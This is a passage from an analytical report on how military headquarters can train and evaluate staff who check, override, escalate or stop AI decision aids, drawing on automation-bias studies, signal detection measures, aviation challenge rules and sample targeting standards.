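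Giving people sources seems to help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a chatbot's help. Participants relied on the chatbot more when it added an explanation, whether its answer was right or wrong. When it provided sources, they relied less on its wrong answers. A military tool that links each claim to the underlying report would make the four-minute check shorter and more likely to happen. However, the link the tool selects may lead back to the same stale entry.

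None of these participants were military staff, and none had a commander waiting for an answer. The best evidence on specific remedies is also much older and comes mainly from simulated cockpits and control rooms. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simple flight simulation, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid, although both groups had the same instruments.

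Medical experts show a similar pattern. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot, but even the experts would have done badly on a test with only wrong suggestions.

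People appear to check an automated aid more thoroughly after experiencing its failures than after only hearing that it can fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. Verifying a diagnosis required opening certain information, and the researchers measured how much of it participants opened. Those who had experienced failures opened more, though still not all of it. An evaluator could use almost the same measure in a headquarters.

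Accountability can also increase checking, depending on what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Telling the airline pilots in the 1998 study that they would have to answer for their performance made no clear difference, but the pilots who already felt accountable checked more. A headquarters that reports its approvals per hour to a higher command, but not their accuracy, is holding its analysts accountable for speed.

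Adding a second person may help less than commanders expect. In another experiment by the same group, pairs missed events the aid didn't report, and followed its wrong directives, as often as individuals did. Teaching participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong directive, but no better at noticing unreported events. The two analysts with 120 minutes between them should probably work through separate recommendations. If a target is dangerous enough to need both of them, each should check it without seeing the other's result.

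## Accepting and overriding recommendations as a training standard

After checking a recommendation, an officer either accepts or overrides it. The share of recommendations that a staff overrides is close to useless as a standard because it doesn't distinguish good overrides from bad ones. A headquarters can easily count overrides, though, because most software logs every click, and a commander who worries about automation bias may want the count to go up.

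### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose an AI tool makes 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and two teams each override 10 of them. Team A overrides nine wrong recommendations and one right one. Team B overrides one wrong recommendation and nine right ones. Assume that overriding a wrong recommendation leads to a correct result and overriding a right one leads to an error.

| | Wrong, overridden | Wrong, accepted | Right, accepted | Right, overridden | Correct results |
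|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 9 | 1 | 89 | 1 | 98 |
| Team B | 1 | 9 | 81 | 9 | 82 |
| Accepting everything | 0 | 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Both teams have an override rate of 10%, but team B would have done better to accept every recommendation without looking. Rejecting ten recommendations at random would also give 82 correct results on average. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows that if a tool is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its recommendations, anywhere from 40% to 100% of their decisions can be correct.

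A minimum number of overrides would be an even worse standard. A team gains one correct result by overriding a wrong recommendation and loses one by overriding a right one. Only ten recommendations are wrong here, so a team that overrides more than 20 must reject more right ones than wrong ones and finish with fewer than 90 correct results.

The 90 in the last row is what *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) calls the "AI floor", the success rate of someone who just hands in the AI's output. An officer could therefore meet a standard of "85% correct decisions" here by approving everything, even though the standard sounds demanding.

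The assumption behind the table works well for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a vehicle is a tank. It works less well for plans, because a staff can reject a bad plan and then write a worse one.

### Hit rate, false overrides and what each mistake costs

Two rates describe the teams much better than one. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a team overrides, which is 90% for team A and 10% for team B. The false-override rate is the share of right recommendations that it overrides, which is 1 in 90 (1.1%) for team A and 9 in 90 (10%) for team B. The sensitivity formula from the discussion of rare faults, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-override rate), gives:

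- Team A: z(0.90) − z(0.011) = 1.28 + 2.29 ≈ 3.6
- Team B: z(0.10) − z(0.10) = 0

A d′ of zero means that a team is as likely to override a right recommendation as a wrong one. The formula gives no finite score for a team that catches every fault, because z of 100% is infinite. Peh and colleagues recommend the usual correction, which adds half a case to the overrides in each group and one case to each group's total. With this correction, team A scores 3.2, team B scores 0.2, and a perfect team scores 4.2.

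Sensitivity doesn't measure how readily a team overrides recommendations, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of accuracy and agreement miss this too. A hypothetical team C catches all ten wrong recommendations but also rejects 20 right ones, so it gets 80 correct results, fewer than team B. In this example, accepting a wrong recommendation means striking a protected building, and a false override delays a valid strike by a day. If the commander counts the first mistake as 20 points and the second as one, team C's mistakes total 20 points, team A's 21 and team B's 189, while accepting every recommendation would total 200. Team C does slightly better than team A, although it is less able to tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

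Signal detection theory also has a rule for how much evidence an officer needs before overriding a recommendation, which Peh and colleagues apply to checking AI output. The rule multiplies the odds that the recommendation is right by the harm of overriding a right recommendation divided by the harm of accepting a wrong one. The odds here are nine to one. If both mistakes are equally harmful, an officer should override only on evidence that is at least nine times as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If accepting a wrong recommendation is nine times as harmful, any evidence that points even slightly toward a fault is enough. Officers won't calculate this during an operation, but the people who write the standard can, and they should include the stakes in the conditions so that officers know which mistake is worse.

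Overriding a correct recommendation can also kill people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The usual example of the opposite mistake, accepting a wrong recommendation, is the Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

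A standard could therefore require a team to override at least eight of ten wrong recommendations and no more than four of 90 right ones. A team that just met this standard would get 94 correct results, four more than if it accepted every recommendation. These figures are illustrative, but the two limits together make it hard to pass by accepting or overriding everything. Peh and colleagues similarly require a candidate to catch errors and leave correct content alone.

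When a staff fails, the trainer has to work out why. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. Telling a staff to be more skeptical may help with the first problem but not with the second, which calls for better evidence or more practice at reading it. The fault may also lie outside the staff. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats the oversight of AI as a signal detection task, notes that a poorly designed interface or too little time can keep people from noticing the relevant cues.

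### Recording an answer before the advice appears

Hit rates measure what a team did with the recommendations, but not whether the recommendations changed anyone's mind. If someone had asked the intelligence officer about the building before the software nominated it, her answer would have helped show whether she approved it in four seconds because she already knew the building or because she had stopped checking the recommendations.

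Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) build two measures on this idea in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Participants answer, see the AI's advice, and then answer again.

- **Relative AI reliance:** among the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance:** among the cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

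Suppose an officer must judge whether each of 100 vehicles is military. Without the tool she is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, both are right about 72 vehicles, both are wrong about two, she alone is right about eight, and the tool alone is right about 18. If she keeps her answer in six of the eight cases, her relative self-reliance is 75%. If she switches in nine of the 18, her relative AI reliance is 50%. She ends up with 72 + 6 + 9 = 87 correct answers, which is better than her own 80 but worse than the tool's 90. She loses two correct answers by accepting bad advice and nine by rejecting good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar calculation and concludes that leaning toward acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate.

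In this example, the officer and the tool agree on 74 of the 100 vehicles. Those cases reveal nothing about her reliance because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with an AI relied on it or reached the same view independently. That leaves 26 useful cases, and only eight of them test whether she resists bad advice. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this shortage by choosing cases so that their AI was wrong half the time, far more often than a headquarters would tolerate.

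First answers also take time. At two minutes each, first answers to all 40 recommendations in an hour would use 80 of the two analysts' 120 minutes before they had checked anything. First answers to a random ten would take 20 minutes. The evaluator could also give the same material to a few officers who never see the tool's output. This would show how hard the cases are without slowing the staff, but not who changed their mind.

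Asking for a first answer can also change the behavior the evaluator wants to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first guess, and that many real decisions don't include an independent judgment before the AI's output arrives. A staff using a target nomination tool, for example, would never have considered most of the buildings on the list without it. To get a first answer, the evaluator has to show the officer the raw image and hide the label, which changes the task. The evaluator should also score the first answers, or an officer could improve her relative AI reliance by answering carelessly at first and then following the tool.

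These drawbacks are worth accepting in a school, where instructors want to know which officers defer too much and which too little. In a full headquarters exercise, it is probably enough to measure hit and false-override rates and collect first answers for a small sample. The ratios are also not fully settled as measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds only limited research on whether they are valid across fields.

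### What people did with right and wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When the AI gave only its answer, participants switched to that answer in about 30% of the cases where they were wrong and it was right, and they resisted wrong advice in about 72% of the cases where they had been right. Another group, which also saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted, switched to right advice more often (39%) and resisted wrong advice about as well (69%). Accuracy stayed close to 55% in both groups, only slightly better than guessing.

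Explanations can do harm as well as good. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more likely to switch to right advice than people who saw explanations based on features of the case, but between 1 and 25% less likely to resist wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. A trainer who measured only how often people switched to right advice would have recommended the examples.

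*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) comes closest to providing a baseline for military tasks. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The study randomized whether the suggestion was right. In a control condition, participants received no suggestion.

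The people who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching after a suggestion from the algorithm. This rose to 25% for people with somewhat more background in AI and fell to 16% for those with the most. The researchers interpret the higher rate in the middle group as overconfidence among people who know a little. If they are right, a short introductory course, like the 45-minute one that every Marine must complete, could give some people just enough knowledge to become overconfident. But the survey compared different people and didn't follow anyone through a course, so this is a hypothesis for trainers to test.

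As a baseline for good judgment, these figures have the same weakness as a raw override rate, because a switch could be right or wrong. The participants were also poor at the task, so they had good reason to take advice. In practice rounds with no time limit, they identified 53% of the aircraft correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer themselves, and counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

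| Outcome, as a share of all contradictions | Cadets (516 cases) | Public (1,592 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

After adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores, the researchers also estimated that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the public. Cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice. The table's percentages combine correct and wrong advice, so cadets must have rejected more than 44.4% of the correct advice. A standard based only on wrong recommendations would have given the cadets a high score without measuring their more common mistake, which was rejecting correct advice.

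Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets volunteered, took the survey three years after the public did, and were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. People may also have rejected some correct advice because they were anchored to an answer they had just given, the same problem as before.

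The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues count this as good calibration, and in real operations it usually would be. But in the experiment the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description did not help predict its accuracy. An officer who trusts a tool because of its test record still has to examine the case at hand.

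### Advice in words

Much of the advice that staffs now receive comes from language models, which can give a fluent reason for any answer. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether explanations in ordinary language help people use AI advice appropriately. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but there was no sign that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

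These participants look more gullible than the cadets, who followed wrong advice about 8% of the time, but the cadet figure covers only cases where the cadet had already given a different answer. Many people who accept wrong advice never had a competing answer. Differences like this make any general figure for automation bias hard to use. *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time even when the recommendations were wrong. A proponent who based a pass mark on that range would make it far too lenient for a task like the cadets'.

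Asking officers how much they rely on a tool is not a good substitute for watching them use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.43), accounting for about 18% of the variation in behavior. A questionnaire after an exercise may show that a staff dislikes a tool, but an evaluator still needs the log to see what the staff did with its output.

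An officer could also pass by pasting the plan and the division order into a second AI tool and copying out the faults it finds. In simulated runs by Peh and colleagues, a current commercial model, given a draft containing errors and the source document, corrected every error in all 15 runs. A headquarters might reasonably use a second tool this way in operations, but the conditions for an evaluation need to state whether one is available. Otherwise, nobody will know whether a GO reflects the officer's skill or the tool's.

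Peh and colleagues deal with this by switching the AI off and asking candidates about their own work. An evaluator could do the same in two minutes by closing the laptop and asking the plans officer why the artillery timetable changed. Peh and colleagues are developing a commercial test and have so far tried their scoring rules only on simulated candidates. Of the 155 that just copied the AI's answer, one reached the passing standard.

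### Plans without an answer key

All these measures work only if someone knows which recommendations are wrong. That person can check whether the system has correctly identified a vehicle in an image by looking again or sending a drone. But Pfaff argues that nobody can know in advance whether a course of action will work, and that people may still disagree afterward. A plan may fail even though it was the best one available, or succeed even though it rested on a false pattern in the data. If evaluators score the staff by who wins the simulated battle, they will reward some bad decisions and punish some good ones.

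However, an evaluator can often identify a flaw in a plan without knowing which plan is best. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for a plan. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits. The players noticed about thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them deferred to the AI, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models may handle resources better. But an evaluator could score this kind of flaw by comparing what the plan needs with what the force has.

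The first part of a planning standard can therefore be a list of flaws that designers planted or found beforehand, with a GO for each one that the staff finds and corrects. Evaluators also need to check the corrections, because a staff that fixes the travel time by sending the column through another brigade's area has introduced a new flaw.

The second part is the reason for the decision. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat propose "narrative audits" that turn a commander's reasoning into a record that others can hold the commander to. For a training standard, the record can be short, but evaluators need a rule for what makes a reason sound. A workable rule is that the reason must point to something specific in the plan, rest on evidence that the officer had at the time, be factually correct, and matter to the decision. The plans officer with the AI-generated river crossing might write any of these:

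| Decision and reason | Mark | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed: "The road march takes 72 minutes, not 40, so the artillery would stop before the column arrives" | GO | Specific, correct and important |
| Rejected: "The tool is bad at unpaved roads" | NO GO | A general warning that the officer hasn't applied to this plan |
| Accepted: "The timings match the movement tables, and the fuel on hand covers both routes" | GO, if both statements are true | Gives evidence from outside the tool |
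| Accepted: "It had the highest score of the four plans" | NO GO | Repeats the tool's own opinion |
| Rejected: "I would cross farther north" | NO GO | A preference with no reason |

The last line will annoy some experienced officers, who may be right about the northern crossing without being able to explain why. Their instinct has some value, and it is sensible to spend a few more minutes studying the northern route or to ask someone who knows it, since either could produce a reason that meets the rule. If the standard accepted a preference without a reason, it would also have to accept one from an officer who was guessing.

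Two officers can give sound reasons for opposite decisions. One accepts a recommendation to make a risky crossing because delay would let the enemy reinforce, while the other rejects it because the brigade has no reserve. If both reasons are true, both officers should get a GO. This part of the standard tests how they handled the recommendation and leaves the choice between risks to the commander.

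Evaluators will sometimes disagree about whether a reason matters enough. Two of them should mark the reason separately, before the simulated battle starts, so that the battle's result can't influence them. Peh and colleagues settle disputes by having the owner of the test make a ruling and add it to a written list of principles, which later markers apply to similar cases. An Army proponent could keep such a list for all divisions.

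People can also write a good reason for a decision they made without thinking. This is most likely when they already like the answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work showing that people may examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. Exercise designers can test for this by having the tool recommend the crossing site the commander favors, with a serious fuel error in the supporting calculation. They can then put the same error into a plan for an unpopular site. If the staff catches the error only in the second plan, it is checking less carefully when it likes the recommendation.

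Scoring trainees on known flaws can't show whether they would catch a flaw that nobody listed, however good the marking is. In another exercise that Wilcox and Metcalf describe, Army strategists in their basic course used AI while drafting a policy response to a Chinese cyberattack. The students left Taiwan out of their proposals, and the AI didn't mention it. The lead facilitator noticed the omission and had seen several classes make it since Taiwan dropped out of the news. An evaluator whose list of flaws came from someone who had also overlooked Taiwan would have given the students a GO.

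## Escalating and stopping as a training standard

Sometimes an officer checks a recommendation and still can't tell whether to accept it. Suppose the software lists a building as an enemy command post, but this morning's drone image shows six school buses parked outside. The intelligence officer may remove a valid target if she overrides the recommendation, or kill children if she accepts it. She needs to escalate, which means passing the decision or her doubt to someone with more authority or knowledge.

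"Escalate when in doubt" would be as hard to score as "exercise appropriate judgment". An evaluator needs to know what should prompt the report, who should receive it, how soon, what it should contain, what happens to the strike in the meantime and what counts as an answer. A sample standard for this officer, with illustrative times, might be:

| Part | Sample standard | What would earn a NO GO |
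|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An independent source contradicts the tool on a critical claim, and the officer can't settle the conflict within four minutes | She notices the buses and approves the target anyway |
| Recipient | The targeting officer or, failing that, the operations officer | She mentions it only to the analyst at the next desk |
| Time limit | Two minutes from the trigger | She saves it for the hourly update |
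| Content | The recommendation, the conflict, the checks so far, the time left and her own advice | "Something looks off with number 31" |
| Pending action | She marks the target "hold", which keeps it off the strike list until the recipient releases it | The target stays on the list while they talk |
| Reply | Within three minutes, the recipient repeats the doubt back, then releases the target, rejects it or orders another check, and gives a reason | "Noted" |

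Holding the strike matters because aircraft can still hit a building at 10:04 after an officer sends a perfect report about it at 10:02. Holding fire is a sensible default when the target is a building, but not when a ship is under missile attack, so the default has to change with the conditions.

An assessor who scores the reply is also scoring the more senior person who gives it. *Maybe I'm not that approachable*, a simulation study of obstetric teams, argues that research has concentrated on making subordinates braver and neglected what leaders do to keep them silent. The officer also needs someone else to go to if the recipient is unhelpful. In an example from APSF, an anesthesia safety foundation, an oncologist rebuffed a nurse who questioned a chemotherapy order. She went to the department chair, who told the oncologist to use the correct protocol. The sample standard should likewise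 let the officer take her doubt to the operations officer if the targeting officer dismisses it without a reason.

### Where triggers come from

Headquarters already have rules for sending decisions upward. Rules of engagement can reserve decisions about certain targets or weapons for a particular level of command. Commanders also list their critical information requirements, the facts they need immediately because a decision depends on them. A commander could add "any AI tool that has received no new data for an hour" to that list without waiting for new doctrine.

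Army risk management adds danger as a reason to escalate. Staffs rate a risk from low to extremely high by its probability and severity, and the higher the rating, the more senior the commander who must accept it. Suppose a staff rates the risk of friendly fire in the river crossing as medium, then learns that the planning tool's unit locations are six hours old. Friendly fire is now more likely, though its severity is unchanged. If the rating rises to high, the decision may have to move up a level.

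These triggers can fail when they depend on the tool being right. A rule that sends every strike near a school to a senior commander does nothing if the database mislabels the school. Some triggers therefore have to respond to the state of the tool and its evidence:

| AI trigger | What the officer can see | How an exercise could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sources conflict | An image contradicts the tool's label | Put a newer image in the folder |
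| Use outside the tested purpose | A tool tested on vehicles in open country is nominating buildings in a town | Move the operation into a town |
| Changed model | The version number differs from the one the unit approved | Change the version overnight without an announcement |
| Untraceable output | The link behind a claim leads to no dated image or report | Break the link on a convincing nomination |

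The AutoPractices Project's toolkit supports two of these triggers. It advises users to keep AI systems, as far as possible, to the circumstances planners anticipated, and it calls for new tests after certain kinds of update. A changed model or an untested use affects everything the tool produces, so the officer should send one report about the tool to the person who manages it for the unit. Reporting each output separately would overwhelm the targeting officer with forty reports an hour.

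A low confidence score is a poor trigger by itself because it would miss cases where the tool is overconfident.

### Challenge rules in cockpits and operating rooms

For decades, Army aviation has trained junior people to challenge senior ones. Under its two-challenge rule, if a crew member fails to respond to two consecutive challenges, another crew member automatically takes over their duties. The U.S. Army Research Institute's *Crew Coordination Exportable Evaluation Package for Army Aviation* (2001), which dates from 1992, explains that the rule counters a natural tendency to believe the pilot at the controls must know what he is doing.

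Purtee (2012), in *Crew Coordination Saved the Day*, describes using the rule in an Apache helicopter. The other pilot, an instructor in command, was descending toward a parked helicopter instead of the open spot behind it. Purtee asked twice whether he saw the parked helicopter, got no answer, took the controls and flew around again. The instructor's microphone had failed. The whole episode lasted about five seconds, so it helped that Purtee didn't have to work out the reason for the silence before acting.

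The rule covers silence, though, and a headquarters will more often have a superior who answers and is wrong. If the instructor had said "I see it" and kept descending, the rule would not have applied, because he had answered. A junior analyst also shouldn't take over a commander's authority to strike. The go-around carries over best, because it takes only a few minutes and leaves the crew free to land later. Similarly, a hold briefly delays a strike and leaves the commander free to order it later.

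The Army's evaluation package also shows how to score a challenge. Evaluators rate crews from 1 to 7 on 13 qualities, including whether they monitor each other and speak up, using written descriptions of a 1, a 4 and a 7. Members of a crew rated 4 for speaking up usually say something when they notice a departure from the plan, while members of a crew rated 1 may stay silent even when there is an obstacle ahead. One simulator scenario includes a seeded fault, in which the operator slowly drains fuel from one side until the crew notices or the imbalance reaches 500 pounds.

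Whether training makes people speak up is less certain. Leedom and colleagues combined three studies in military aviation and found that standardized training in specific behaviors improved coordination and performance more than keeping the same crews together. They also found that changes in behavior showed the training's effect more reliably than changes in attitude did. Most of the other research is medical. *Investigating voice in action teams* reviews 26 studies, of which 22 are from healthcare and two are from the military. Only one of the 26 was a field study.

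In the medical trial with the strongest design, *Improving Anesthesiologists' Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room*, Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart (2015) randomly assigned 71 practicing anesthesiologists to a 50-minute workshop before or after a simulated operation. The simulation gave them reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist. Those who had already taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more in any of the three situations. An earlier study by Pian-Smith and colleagues found that teaching improved how often or how well residents challenged other physicians. But O'Donovan and McAuliffe (2020), in *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, note that the residents knew they would get chances to speak up and still scored lower than the researchers expected. Their review of 14 programs found mixed results overall.

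Repeated practice looks more promising than a single class. In *Training novice anaesthesiology trainees to speak up for patient safety* (2019), 22 trainees went through four simulated scenarios during a week-long course. Some also received an extra lesson on speaking up, and the observers who scored the trainees didn't know which ones. Scores rose over the week in both groups, and the lesson made no significant difference. Every trainee practiced, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the test. The study gives a headquarters a modest reason to use an hour of training for several short drills instead of a lecture.

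Evaluators will also have to decide what counts as a challenge. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, a study of 39 clinicians, an obstetrician made scripted errors, and junior staff mostly responded with indirect hints. An officer who says "This image is from this morning" could be giving a warning or just describing the image. This is another reason to require the officer's own advice in the report, in clear terms such as "I advise holding the target because of the buses."

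The person playing the superior also affects the result. Facilitators in *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* wondered whether their actors had been too mild, making it easier for students to object, so at least some runs of an exercise should have an impatient targeting officer. Anesthesiologists in the Raemer trial named uncertainty about the problem, respect for experience and fear of repercussions among their main hurdles to speaking up. A written trigger helps with the uncertainty because an officer only has to see that two sources conflict, without being sure which is right.

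### Referrals that make things worse

A staff can also refer too many decisions. If the targeting officer spends five minutes on each referral, one person can handle at most 12 an hour. A staff that refers a third of its 40 hourly recommendations exceeds that limit. The evaluator should count needless referrals, meaning those where the officer had the authority, evidence and time to settle the matter. The standard might allow two an hour, but only if it also requires the staff to make every mandatory referral, because otherwise the staff could meet the standard by referring nothing.

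Some officers will refer a hard case mainly to make somebody else responsible for it. "Request guidance" is easy to write but leaves a busy superior to redo the analysis. Recipients should send back any report that lacks the officer's checks and advice, unless there is no time, and evaluators should score recipients on whether they do this. The superior is then responsible for the decision, while the officer remains answerable for the checks.

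A second approver can fail by repeating the first one's answer. The Australian proposal for a second authority on high-harm strikes has this weakness unless the second person examines the evidence. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, discuss "nominal human control", in which people are present mainly to satisfy a policy and have little influence. A colonel who has ten seconds to press a button next to a green "approved" label would fit that description. Designers can test for this by attaching a first approval to a seeded error and sending it to the second approver. The second approver should record an answer before seeing the first one, and receives a NO GO for approving the error.

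### When there is no time to refer

The sample standard allows up to nine minutes from the start of the check to the reply, but the Australian commander in the earlier example had ninety seconds. Shortening every step to fit that time would make the check much less thorough, so the commander has to make part of the decision beforehand.

Boardman and McNeish, who work at Britain's defense laboratory, note that people may be unable to supervise a system in real time because communications fail, events move too fast or there are too many systems to watch. Commanders can still set abort criteria and limits on time, place and behavior in advance. For example, a brigade commander might authorize a section leader to use a tank-hunting drone swarm against armored vehicles inside a marked area for 30 minutes after the last confirmed sighting. The leader must abort if the swarm leaves the area or a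 civilian vehicle comes within 200 meters of the target.

An evaluator can score the commander on those limits before launch and the section leader on following them afterward. If exercise designers send a bus toward the tanks and the section leader keeps attacking, the leader fails. If the order never mentioned civilian vehicles, the commander fails too. That omission doesn't excuse the leader, because the law of war applies with or without an abort criterion.

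U.S. Army Cyber Command is making a similar advance decision about AI agents, which carry out tasks on networks as well as offering advice. In *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, Ceder (2026) reports that, according to the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, each agent has the same work role as a human and trains for it. Personnel watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Eubank said that, as of October, all of the work still had a human in the loop, and every team of agents checked in with the human team daily.

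The board can decide on a whole type of task at once, so people wouldn't have to refer every case. It's less clear how much observation is enough. An agent that completes 100 similar tasks without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. At that pace, a daily check-in would cover roughly three months of one person's work, so people could only sample it. Ceder's account doesn't include the board's criteria for granting or withdrawing permission. A trainer would need both, because an agent that did well in September may be running on a different model in October.

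### Stopping the tool

An officer who overrides a recommendation leaves the tool running for everyone else, so stopping the tool is a separate action. The closest policy basis for stopping it is the Defense Department's 2020 principle that AI be "governable", which calls for designing AI with the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Engineers can meet that requirement by building a switch, but a unit still has to decide who may use it.

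For a planning or targeting tool, any operator should be able to suspend its output to their own section and report this within two minutes. The operations officer could stop it for the whole headquarters, and only the commander could restart it. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a mistaken stop usually causes some delay, while a faulty tool can keep adding bad targets. With a missile-defense aid, however, a mistaken stop could lose the ship, so the commander should name one person on each watch who may stop it, and the crew should practice switching to manual control.

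A staff can also slow the tool instead of stopping it. The AutoPractices Project lists slowing a system as one way for people to intervene. Cutting the tool from 40 recommendations an hour to 20 would let the two analysts check every one. This would suit a staff that has lost some confidence in the tool but has no evidence of a serious fault.

A single bad recommendation shouldn't normally lead staff to stop a tool, since every tool makes mistakes. Two nominations in an hour that rest on the same outdated database entry are a better reason to stop it, because the cause may affect many other nominations. The unusual but sound recommendations in an exercise will also show whether staff stop a tool that is working.

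Stopping the tool does not affect recommendations that have already gone out. Suppose the staff stops the tool at 9:00 and finds that the fault began at 6:00. At 40 an hour, the tool produced 120 recommendations in that time. Under the time budget described earlier, the analysts checked 25 an hour and passed on the other 15, so 45 went out unchecked. Checking those would take the two analysts 90 minutes. The other 75 may need another look if the first check relied on the same faulty source. The critical measure should therefore be whether the staff found and held everything the fault could have affected, including targets already with another headquarters.

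The operation continues while the tool is stopped, so the staff needs a saved copy of the target list, a map that doesn't depend on the tool and a realistic goal for work by hand, perhaps five nominations an hour instead of 40. An officer is unlikely to stop a tool if the headquarters has never worked without it. Evaluators can measure how long the staff takes to produce its first nomination by hand and check whether the staff starts with the most urgent targets.

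Before the commander restarts the tool, the staff should run it on a few old cases with known answers, including the ones that exposed the fault. If the supplier has changed the model, the staff should also include cases the old version got right, in case the fix has broken something else.

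## A collective evaluation outline for a headquarters, scored on an example exercise

A brigade headquarters can make a bad decision even if each of its officers handles the AI tool well. Its operations, intelligence, fires, engineer and supply sections work on the same plan at the same time, passing figures, corrections and doubts to one another and to the commander. An evaluator who watches only one desk will miss problems that arise in these exchanges.

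### What only a team can show

Suppose an AI-generated plan for a river crossing relies on a bridge that can supposedly carry 70 tons, roughly the weight of a tank. The plans officer means to ask the engineers about it. Meanwhile, the supply section copies the figure into its fuel plan, and the fires section times its artillery for tanks arriving over that bridge. By the decision brief, three sections are using the figure. The commander may think three sources agree on it, but all three sections got it from the same line of AI output.

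A label that stays with the figure could prevent this. USAREUR-AF's *Training and Evaluation Outlines* (2026), a draft for the Maven Smart System, includes something similar. The draft carries the name of US Army Europe and Africa, but it is marked unofficial and appears on a website outside the government's domain, so its origin is uncertain. In one task, a trainee sets up AI software that extracts lessons from documents. Every lesson must start with the status "Draft" and wait for human review, and the trainee fails if the software publishes any lesson unreviewed.

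The draft is less useful on how people judge AI output. In another task, a user asks the AI a question and must state whether the answer is "reasonable or suspect", but none of the five scored measures checks whether the user is right. The critical measure only requires the user to state that AI output needs human verification. A user could recite this, accept a false answer and still receive a GO. One task for people who maintain AI models includes a seeded error, but the task tests whether their monitoring software detects the error.

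Sections can also leave a claim unchecked because each assumes another is checking it. In many command posts, a junior officer called the battle captain tracks incoming information. *The Brigade Battle Captain* (Wampler, Centric and Salter, 1998) cites a study of 35 battle captains at two Army training centers. Their units either hadn't defined the job or had described it in too little detail, and nearly half of the officers had held it for less than six months. Staffs may well have improved since then, but tracking unchecked AI claims is a new duty that could just as easily be left unassigned.

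Doubts can also get lost on the way to the commander. If a doubt has to pass through four people and each passes it on 90% of the time, it reaches the commander only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), even though each person could look reliable in an individual test.

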